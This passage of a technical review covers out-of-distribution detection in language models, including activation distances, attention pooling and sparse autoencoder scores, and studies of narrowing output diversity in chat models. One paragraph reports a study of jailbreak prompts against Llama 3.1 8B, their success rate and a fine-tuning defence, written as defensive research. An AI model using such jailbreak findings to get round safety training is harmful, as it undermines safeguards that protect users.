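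For classifiers, the usual version computes a separate mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one. Either way, the method amounts to fitting Gaussian densities to the activations, so like the likelihood, it describes only the familiar data and omits the other half of the density ratio. It may still improve on the likelihood if activations reflect content better than raw pixels or exact wording do.

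### Which detector worked on LLaMA

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested this approach on LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, at sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They represented each text by the activation vector of its last token and compared Mahalanobis distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the vectors' directions. They also tried a softmax detector, which has the model classify the text and uses the probability of the most likely category.

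In two of the four tests, the unfamiliar texts came from other datasets. The other two split one dataset of requests by category, so transfers might count as familiar and balance enquiries as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs for models without fine-tuning.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | LLaMA size | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Other datasets | 7B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
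| | | 65B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.776 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Other datasets | 7B | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.441 |
| | | 65B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.616 |
| Half of the banking categories | The other half | 7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.720 |
| | | 65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.823 |
| Half of the travel categories | The other half | 7B | 0.895 | 0.887 | 0.584 |
| | | 65B | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.739 |

Both distances separated texts from different datasets almost perfectly, but those texts also differ in length and format. Model size mattered in the banking and travel tests, which are more informative. With a threshold that passed 95% of familiar travel requests, cosine distance missed 74% of the unfamiliar ones on the 7B model and 8% on the 65B model. Fine-tuning on the familiar categories also helped, raising the 7B model's AUROC with Mahalanobis distance from 0.895 to 0.980 on travel requests.

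Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine distance is the best of the detectors, although it performed almost the same as Mahalanobis distance when reference examples were plentiful and clearly better only when they were scarce. With one example per category, a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B had an AUROC of 0.5 with Mahalanobis distance on all four tests and at least 0.905 with cosine distance. Mahalanobis distance did worse because it requires a covariance matrix, which cosine distance does not. The 7B model's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which a handful of examples cannot determine.

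They also offer a geometric explanation for LLaMA 7B's lead over RoBERTa, a smaller model from 2019. In RoBERTa, the vectors of different requests point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999, so the cosine distances between them are all close to zero. For LLaMA, the average similarity was 0.47. This can explain only part of LLaMA's lead. On banking requests, after fine-tuning, LLaMA's AUROC was 0.171 higher than RoBERTa's with cosine distance and 0.137 higher with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean vector, so a direction shared by all the vectors shouldn't affect it. LLaMA's activations probably also separate meanings better.

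None of these tests shows whether a text was familiar to LLaMA, because its pretraining text almost certainly included film reviews and questions about bank balances. The distances measure how much a text differs from the sample Liu and colleagues chose, using the model only to measure similarity.

### When averaging over tokens hides the anomaly

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found that perplexity was an unreliable detector, with AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.91 on summarisation and from 0.34 to 0.66 on translation, depending on the outliers. It proposed detectors based on the model's internal activations instead. Summarisation and translation systems produce a vector for every token, so a detector must combine them. The basic version averages a text's token vectors and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Another version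 fits a second Gaussian to general web text and compares the two distances, much as a likelihood ratio compares two models.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how averaging token vectors can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose every familiar text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The token vectors clearly differ, but the average for every text is close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two kinds of text.

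Their remedy is attention pooling, which replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The detector learns a query vector w and gives more weight to tokens that match it. In the example, suppose w is (1, 1) and closer tokens match better. For a familiar text, nearly all the weight goes to the token at (1, 1), so the weighted average is near (1, 1). For an unfamiliar text, both tokens are equally far from w, so they get equal weight and the average is (0, 0), which is now different from the familiar text's average.

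The full detector uses many queries. For each query, it computes one weighted average of the text's tokens and another of all tokens in the reference data, projects both onto the query, and squares the difference. The distance is the sum of these squares. Training adjusts the queries to make this distance small for familiar texts, with an extra term that prevents every query from shrinking to zero. If the weights are forced to be equal and there are as many queries as coordinates, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average.

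Hofmann and colleagues tested a summariser trained on BBC articles and an English–French translator. The table averages over four collections of unfamiliar texts for summarisation and eight for translation. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar texts that fall below the threshold when it is set so that 95% of familiar texts fall below it.

| Detector | Summarisation AUROC | Missed | Translation AUROC | Missed |
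|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.638 | 63% | 0.723 | 77% |
| Mahalanobis distance of the averaged input activations | 0.884 | 40% | 0.710 | 80% |
| Attention pooling of the input activations | 0.989 | 5% | 0.748 | 75% |

The largest improvement was on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Mahalanobis distance missed 92% of these articles, while attention pooling missed 13%. Such articles are a practical concern because summarisers trained on BBC articles often respond to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted", as Hofmann and colleagues report.

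Translation remained difficult for every detector. Attention pooling did somewhat better on the activations from which the model generates its output, but still missed 70%. Perplexity was more competitive in translation than in summarisation, which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to perplexity depending partly on how many good answers exist. A source sentence has few acceptable translations, so low probabilities are a sign of trouble. But an article has many good summaries, and the model must spread its probability among them even when the article is familiar.

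The reference distribution in these experiments is the data for one narrow task. Hofmann and colleagues also tried the method on a language model with 160 million parameters but left large models, for which the reference distribution is ambiguous, to future work.

### Features that are missing, and features that get in the way

Attention pooling can recover information that averaging loses, but not a distinction that the model never represented. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, and the dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A classifier that only has to separate cats from vehicles can use features such as fur and legs, so it doesn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs.

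To measure how common this problem is, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a model's activations. They trained it on examples of both, which no real detector has, and tested it on new images from the same two sources. They did this for each combination of four ImageNet classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories that ImageNet lacks. With activations from a much larger model pretrained on internet-scale data, its error (1 minus AUROC) was still more than 5%.

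They overstate the result when they call this error irreducible for any detector that uses the features, because a linear oracle can only draw a flat boundary. If unfamiliar vectors surrounded the familiar ones evenly on all sides, the oracle would do no better than chance, while Mahalanobis distance would separate them easily. The oracle's error is a useful estimate of how much information the features lack, but not a strict bound.

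Activations can contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar items and still give a poor distance score, because variation in many directions can hide a difference in a few. Suppose the vectors have 1,000 independent directions, each scaled to a variance of 1, and an unfamiliar class is shifted by four standard deviations in one of them. Distance along that direction alone detects the unfamiliar items with an AUROC of 0.995. But the squared Mahalanobis distance adds up all 1,000 directions. For familiar items it averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the shift raises that average by only 16, so the AUROC falls to about 0.60.

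Li and colleagues found this effect in real classifiers. They identified the main directions of variation in familiar and unfamiliar images together, then kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the best detection. This improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the directions this way required knowing the outliers. Directions that helped one classifier detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. Methods that try to find the relevant directions from familiar data alone helped little or not at all on the more recent architectures they tested.

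These experiments used image classifiers, and the first problem may be milder in large language models. Representing the difference between cats and dogs helps a model predict text about pets. The second problem should persist, because a larger model has more directions in which an input can vary harmlessly.

### Uncertainty about the answer

Softmax detectors respond to the model's uncertainty about which label to give. Li and colleagues show that this uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Classifiers are unsure how to label some ImageNet photographs because they contain several objects, even though the photographs come from the same source as the training data. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. To test unfamiliar inputs that leave a model confident, Li and colleagues took BART, a language model fine-tuned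 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and ran it on a dataset that pairs questions with sentences. With a threshold that passed 95% of familiar pairs, uncertainty-based detectors missed more than 92% of the unfamiliar ones.

A more refined approach measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the model's parameters. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment with a simple Bayesian classifier, more training data did make detection worse. This argument depends on the data eventually determining the model's behaviour on every input. A more flexible model could have many parameter settings that give the same outputs on all familiar inputs but different outputs on unfamiliar ones, so the objection applies to some measures of epistemic uncertainty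 more than others.

### Sparse autoencoders and a world without typos

Distances treat an activation vector as a point and say little about why it is unusual. Interpretability research tries to break the vector into meaningful parts. A language model seems to represent many more concepts than it has coordinates, so each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and single coordinates are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to describe each activation vector h as a combination of a few such directions:

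f = ReLU(Wh + b),  ĥ = Df

W, b and D are learned parameters. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so no entry of f is negative. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of D gives that feature's direction. ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, and this penalty keeps most of them at zero. One SAE for Llama 3.1 8B converts vectors of 4,096 coordinates into 65,536 features.

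Suresh and colleagues use SAEs to trace where a language model's ability to generalize runs out. They expect an unfamiliar input either to need more features than usual or to be reconstructed badly, and combine the two signs into an "energy score":

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σᵢ fᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i is active. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. A feature active on half of the training examples has a weight of 0, one active on 1% has a weight of 4.6, and one active on 0.01% has a weight of 9.2.

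Suresh and colleagues tested the score on their small network because misspelled words are clearly unfamiliar to it. The network was trained on TinyStories, a collection of typo-free stories written by GPT-4. It read one character at a time because an ordinary tokenizer can split a misspelled word into quite different tokens, and a change in activations might then reflect the new split instead of the misspelling.

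The number of active features in one middle layer grew by nearly 30% as the share of misspelled words rose from none to all. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing texts with typos from clean ones. Entropy is a standard measure of the model's uncertainty.

| Words with a typo | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.815 | 0.762 | 0.573 |
| 80% | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.784 |

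The score also varied with style, averaging 528 for the stories, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. Fine-tuning the model on the high-scoring misspelled texts reduced its later prediction errors on such texts more than fine-tuning on the low-scoring ones. This suggests that the score identifies texts the model can still learn from.

In this experiment the energy score tracks the model's training data because the SAE was trained on activations from the same stories as the model. That is not true for Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAE was trained on activations from a collection of chatbot conversations. Typos raised the score there too, but the scores of clean and misspelled texts overlapped more. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's training data, which probably contained many typos. The SAE's training data could also explain it, since both s and pᵢ depend on that data. A high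 score may therefore mean that a text is unlike the chatbot conversations, even if Llama's pretraining corpus contained plenty of similar text.

Suresh and colleagues also applied the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Of 9,938 such prompts, 4,571 succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B. Successful prompts activated more features than unsuccessful ones, but a detector based on the number of additional features classified only 68% of prompts correctly. They then fine-tuned the model so that successful jailbreaks produced features like those of unsuccessful ones, which cut the success rate on new prompts from 46% to 7%. This is a promising defence, but weak evidence that jailbreaks work by being unfamiliar, because pushing a prompt's activations towards those of refused prompts should produce refusals whatever made the prompt effective.

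A similar doubt applies to their experiment on error-filled speech transcripts. Fine-tuning the model to align the features of transcripts with those of clean text raised the share of exactly correct answers on transcripts from 49% to 58%. But it also raised the share on clean text from 60% to 68%, so most of the gain may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity.

### How features follow one another through the layers

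The energy score uses one layer at a time. Shaheen and Mendelson instead check whether the features active in each layer lead to the usual features in the next. Two requests might activate the same features in one layer but different ones in the next.

They use existing SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. At each layer they average the features over a text's tokens, discard those that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest. From texts within the chosen domain, they count how often feature i in one layer occurs together with feature j in the next, and turn the counts into probabilities:

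p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) is the count for the pair, N(i) is the total count of pairs that begin with i, D is the number of features, and α is a small constant that gives unseen pairs a nonzero probability. A new text's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its pairs, so unusual transitions raise the score.

A simpler version only checks whether a combination of features ever occurred in the domain's texts. Across twelve pairings of familiar and unfamiliar data, its average AUROC rose from 0.84 with single features to 0.92 with transitions, which are pairs of features from adjacent layers. Extending the combinations to three layers did not improve it further. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that lists of three-layer combinations include many accidental ones.

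On several datasets with closely related topics, the full method was competitive with the likelihood ratio between a base model and a fine-tuned one, without fine-tuning the language model. It did badly with the smaller Gemma model on CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 narrowly defined purposes. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the features being too coarse, so that requests with different purposes activate mostly the same features. Averaging over tokens may also contribute, for the reason Hofmann and colleagues give.

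The signal tracks the domain that the operator has chosen, so it doesn't reveal what the underlying model finds unfamiliar.

### Features for known and unknown names

Some internal features seem to track what a model knows. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in activation space that indicate whether a model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

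The researchers also showed that changing the activations along these directions made a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. The directions appear to interfere with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about an entity to the position where the answer begins. The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that training the model as an assistant reused a mechanism the base model already had.

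This evidence is stronger than a correlation between a score and a label, because the researchers intervened on the signal and observed the effect. But the signal tracks whether the model can recall facts about a name, not whether the name was in its training data. An obscure footballer's name may appear there several times without the model retaining anything about him, and the model should then treat the name as unknown. A detector built on these features could warn that an answer is likely to be invented, but it would not flag a bizarre question about a famous footballer, because the name is known.

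### Reading familiarity from the weights alone

All of these methods need data besides the model, either a set of reference texts or examples for training an SAE. An informal online post, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, proposes a method that uses only the model's weights. It records the activation vector for an input at an intermediate layer, changes the input slightly, and records the vector again. The method treats the input as familiar if the cosine similarity between the two vectors falls a lot, and as unfamiliar if it hardly falls.

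The author reasons that a network discards information irrelevant to its task, so training should spread out the regions of input space that matter for the task and compress the rest. A small change to an unfamiliar input should then make little difference inside the network. The author tried this with photographs, both unaltered and scribbled on, and reported that someone else had reproduced the method in language models.

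Commenters pointed to existing work, including gradient-based detectors, which also measure how a network responds to small changes. The author replied that the methods they cited need a dataset, labels or a classifier, which is a fair distinction. Another commenter noted that the evidence came from four images and that the difference was not large, and asked why a network shouldn't respond strongly to changes in some familiar inputs and weakly to changes in others. The author answered by restating the theory of compressed regions, which doesn't rule out that possibility.

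The effect may also not always run in the proposed direction. Good classifiers learn to ignore harmless variation in familiar images, such as a small change in lighting, which would make them less sensitive to changes in familiar inputs. The method measures sensitivity, and the connection between sensitivity and training data remains a conjecture.

Land and Bartolo's search for glitch tokens shows that weights can carry a trace of the training data. But their search had a known mechanism and token counts to confirm its results, and the new proposal has neither. The proposal also needs some reference data. A fall in similarity of 0.02 doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar until someone has measured the typical fall for inputs known to be familiar, so the weights alone can at most rank inputs and cannot supply a threshold.

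## What language models produce when asked for ideas

A model's outputs are easier to interpret than its activations. We can estimate a model's default outputs for a prompt by sending that prompt many times and counting the answers.

The counts also depend on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Top-p sampling then discards unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.9, the program keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches 90%. The large sampling studies described here mostly used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. If a model assigns "river" a probability of 91% and "thief" 5% after "Time is a", a top-p of 0.9 keeps only "river", so "thief" will never appear there however often we repeat the prompt.

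### Starting from almost no prompt

Kwon and Zou collected their 256,000 texts using 36 openings that name no topic. The openings came in six styles, with six of each, including conversational phrases, announcements of step-by-step reasoning ("Let's break this down."), beginnings of articles ("This article presents,") and bare punctuation. Each of the sixteen models continued randomly chosen openings for up to 4,096 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the sixteen, then labelled every text by subject. When two other models also labelled a subsample, all three agreed on only 63% of the texts, but the overall pattern of subjects was similar whichever model labelled them.

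The subjects ranged widely, from archaeology to cooking, but each family of models had clear preferences.

| Model family | Texts on programming or mathematics | Programming texts rated advanced or expert | Characteristic subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | 68.2% | Algorithm problems, number theory |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 35.7% | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 56.4% | Religion (4.6%, against under 0.05% for GPT-OSS) |
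| Llama | Lowest of the four | 27.6% | Literature, psychology, philosophy |

These preferences remained when Kwon and Zou split the openings of each style in half and compared the results. But they varied with the style of the opening. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational phrases and bare punctuation, while beginnings of articles led more often to medicine and biology. Even an opening without a topic contains information about the kind of document the model is continuing, so the percentages describe the models' behaviour on this mix of openings.

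Leaving out the chat markup had a larger effect. Kwon and Zou gave fourteen models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." with and without the markup. With it, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the comparisons were more varied and included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. They judged the variety from example answers and a two-dimensional plot and did not count the metaphors.

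Chat models receive most of their post-training inside this markup, so a prompt without it is unlike most of that training. Omitting the markup also makes some outputs break down, and 6.8% of the texts ended up repeating a phrase. The experiment is therefore better evidence of tendencies that remain from training than of what chat users would see.

### The claim of an artificial hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied the more common case, where a user asks a chat model for something with many good answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as for a motto or a product description, and sampled 50 responses to each from every model. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25.

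Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with a separate embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions, so their cosine similarity is close to 1. For each model and request, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 responses. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases.

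The paper's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional projection of the embeddings of 1,250 responses showed a large group comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. One version of the paper concluded that the responses "form just two primary clusters". The version online in October 2026 more cautiously describes two visually prominent regions in the projection.

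### What the reanalysis found

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using new data and responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. For the new data, they asked fifteen newer models for metaphors about time and eleven other topics, sampling 50 responses per model for each topic.

A two-dimensional plot can make data look simpler than they are. In the new data, the two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all produced more than two clusters, but the number ranged from 4 to 52 across methods, settings and topics, so we can't use it to determine how many different ideas the models produced.

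Schaeffer and colleagues measured this more directly by having a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each response and record what it compared time to. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% used a river. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), and there were many rarer ones. The shares total more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, 90.2% of responses used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

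So the responses were highly concentrated, but on one idea instead of two, and weaving was only one of many alternatives. Time was also a favourable example for the hivemind claim, because individual models' responses varied less on this topic than on any of the other eleven.

The similarity threshold is also a problem because Jiang and colleagues compared the similarities with those of randomly paired responses, which usually answer different requests and score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. A better baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs using a language model's labels and, separately, clusters of embeddings. The median similarity was about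 0.70 with labels and 0.72 with clusters. Similarity exceeded 0.8 for 20% of the pairs identified with labels and 32% of those identified with clusters.

The average similarity between a model's answers can change little even when the number of ideas changes a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that two answers have a similarity of 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they don't. If a model chooses evenly among ten ideas, a random pair shares an idea 10% of the time, so the average similarity is 0.715. If the model always uses the same idea, the average is 0.85. The difference of 0.135 is small compared with the gap between either average and the similarity of unrelated texts, which is 0.1 or 0.2.

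This better comparison shows that the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is between 1.9 and 3.1 times the share among pairs with different ideas. The different-idea pairs also come from language models, so any style the models share within a topic raises the similarity of those pairs too. Measuring how much of the remaining similarity is specific to models would require answers written by people.

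### Counting ideas by their effective number

A simple count of distinct ideas treats one that appears once in a thousand answers the same as one that appears in half of them. The effective number of ideas corrects for this by weighting ideas by their shares. If idea i has share pᵢ, the effective number is

N = exp(H), where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If k ideas are equally common, N equals k. For two ideas with shares of 85% and 15%,

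H = −0.85 ln 0.85 − 0.15 ln 0.15 ≈ 0.138 + 0.285 = 0.423

and N ≈ 1.5. There are two ideas, but the answers are about as varied as if there were one and a half equally common ones.

If we divide the 15% equally among fifteen rarer ideas, H rises to 0.829 and N to 2.3. There are now sixteen ideas instead of two, yet N has risen by less than one. A low effective number shows that one idea dominates, but there may still be many alternatives. Researchers should therefore report the share of the most common idea and describe the tail.

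For example, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of 6.23 for all the metaphors for time in 750 responses. But 132 of the responses, mostly from five of the fifteen models, listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number was 1.86. Of the 37 different metaphors in the data, 26 appeared only in responses that listed several.

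### How much people vary

Neither study had a reliable sample of human answers. Human writers might also favour the river, because people have compared time to one since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online participants but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took human answers from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 390 open-ended prompts across 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and sampled 50 responses to each prompt from 23 open models. The table gives average cosine similarities between answers to the same prompt.

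| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, sampled repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

It is fairest to compare different models with different people, because nobody asked the same person for fifty answers. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages. Repeated answers from one model were even more alike, so switching models adds more variety than resampling one.

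Length is a possible confounder, since the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. Davey and colleagues checked this for repeated samples from one model by cutting every answer to at most 500 characters. The gap between models and people barely changed, whether they measured similarity in an embedding space or by shared four-character sequences. They did not repeat the check when comparing different models, so length could still explain some of the difference between 0.750 and 0.657. They also measured text similarity rather than counting ideas, so a shared style could account for part of the gap.

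In Basque, answers from different models varied more than answers from different people. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent strings in languages other than English, and such strings have little in common, so a high diversity score can be a sign of failure. More generally, the better a model translated from English into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were compared with human ones. This association remained after Davey and colleagues excluded model-language pairs in which the model often wrote in the wrong language. They did not vary the models' competence experimentally, so the result doesn't show that learning a language better makes a model's answers less varied.

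### How outputs become narrow

Pretraining makes common ideas more likely. A model that predicts text well should complete "time is" with "a river" more often than with "a glacier" if writers do. Differences in training data may also explain some of the preferences of model families. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen writes so many exam questions because its developers trained it on many of them. But a model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would still use the rarer comparisons about as often as people do. Its answers would vary less than human ones only if something after pretraining made the common ideas even more likely.

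Human raters are one plausible cause. Developers often train assistants on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and report finding it in datasets of such judgements.

The standard mathematics of preference training shows how a small bias can have a large effect. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y before this training and r(y) the reward that raters' judgements imply. Training raises the average reward but penalizes departures from p, with a strength β. The best solution is

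q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Now suppose several answers are equally good, but raters give each a bonus of α ln p(y) for familiarity. Substituting this for r(y) gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Three ideas with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% end up with about 78%, 20% and 2%, and the effective number of ideas falls from 2.5 to 1.8. The rarest idea loses most of its share even though raters thought it as good as the others. Its probability is still above zero, so a different prompt may bring it back.

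Models sometimes lose variety before developers train them on preference judgements, so those judgements can't be the whole explanation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages: training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Instruct lost most of its variety in the preference stage, but Think had already lost it in the first stage. Rewarding correct answers can also narrow outputs. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the variety the base model had shown, as Instruct came to rely on the dominant correct method.

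In the same study, whether the outputs became more or less varied depended on the measure. On story-writing prompts, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while an embedding-based score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories were still not copies of one story, since they made logically different claims when tested for this.

### Choosing a topic before writing

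G. and Lindsey (2026) argue in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a post-trained model settles on a topic before it produces the first word. They sampled 50 completions from a post-trained model and its base model for each of eight prompts that leave the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". On every prompt, the post-trained model's most common topic appeared more often than the base model's, and its completions mentioned fewer topics overall.

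This alone doesn't show when the model makes the choice, since it might simply have a strong preference when it reaches the word for the food. G. and Lindsey therefore replaced the start of the answer with an opening like "Haggis is" after the open prompt, let the model continue, and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities. For comparison, they put the same opening after a prompt that asked about haggis. In the post-trained model, entropy was higher after the open prompt on all eight topics, as we would expect if the model had been about to write about something else. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but its abstract and figure support this one.) In the base model, the replaced opening had the reverse effect, perhaps because it narrowed a choice that was still open.

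The result may have a simpler explanation. Other experiments in the paper show that any surprising token tends to raise the entropy of what follows, and "Haggis" is a surprising start to an answer about an unspecified food. The entropy might therefore rise even if the model has not stored a plan.

A further experiment separates the two explanations better. A language model stores vectors for each token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer an open prompt and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the model had written its answer, they replaced the vectors stored for the user's prompt with those from a prompt about a specific topic. In all eight cases, there was some point at which this replacement made the model wrongly report that someone else had written the opening. Conversely, when they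 had supplied the opening, substituting vectors from a prompt that matched it reduced the probability of a correct report to below 1% in four of five cases.

The answer stayed the same in these tests, so the change cannot be due to how surprising its words were. The model must have compared the answer with information stored at the prompt. But the replacement vectors came from prompts that name a topic, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the model stores a topic it chose itself when the prompt names none. G. and Lindsey also note that their prompts were simple and their models were much less capable than the best ones.

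Their measurements also fit the effect of the chat markup. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote as the assistant, the median entropy of its next-token probabilities was 0.02 nats, equivalent to about 1.02 equally likely tokens. When it read web text without the markup, the median was 1.74 nats, or about 5.7 tokens. The two conditions differ in more than the markup, but in further tests the assistant format and the model's own text each lowered entropy. Post-training therefore seems to narrow outputs most when the model is answering as an assistant.

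### Asking for more variety

If post-training makes common ideas dominant without removing less common ones, a better prompt or sampling method might recover the less common ideas. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability is too far below that of the most likely token. The responses were still similar, and they argued that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p was a poor test. They reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's creators had collected and found no evidence that it increases diversity.

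They instead tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. One asked for an unexpected source of inspiration, and another told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. All five increased the variety of the embeddings. The poet version raised their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, from 44 to 120 across all models.

The effect on ideas was much smaller. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The share of responses that the labelling model could not classify also rose from 20% to about 40%, which makes both results harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test the quality of the new metaphors, some of which may have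 been original and others just obscure.

In verbalized sampling, a method proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the user requests five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and a program then picks one according to those probabilities. The method makes sense if raters prefer familiar answers, because a model asked for one joke typically gives a well-known one, whereas a typical list of five includes some less common jokes. However, the model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would produce each joke when asked for only one.

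*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers. The table gives coverage, the percentage of possible answers that the model found, on a set of simple questions with many answers.

| Answers allowed | Llama 8B, plain request | Llama 8B, verbalized sampling | GPT-4o, plain request | GPT-4o, verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
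| 10 | 48.0% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.5% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 92.0% |

The plain request did better at every list length above one answer, though the two prompts also differ in format, so the comparison isn't entirely clean. Asking for probabilities raised Llama's coverage at 100 answers from 83.0% to 89.3% in a format closer to that of verbalized sampling. Stating probabilities may help a little in some formats, but most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a long list. Both models are old, and listing answers to a simple question is easier than inventing good metaphors.

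### From default outputs to reachable outputs and competence

An idea that appears in default outputs is reachable, but an idea's absence doesn't show that it is unreachable. If an idea has probability p in each sample, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. An idea with a probability of 1% is absent from 50 samples about 61% of the time, and it takes about 300 samples without it to be 95% confident that its probability is below 1%. Even then, the limit applies only to that prompt and sampling method. Changing the prompt can produce many more ideas. In the table above, both models could list more than 90% of the answers to questions for which a single answer covered 6%.

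To claim that an output is unreachable, researchers would have to try many ordinary prompts, including requests for lists and for unusual answers. If none of them produced the output, that would be reasonable evidence that users are unlikely to get it, but not proof, because another prompt may work.

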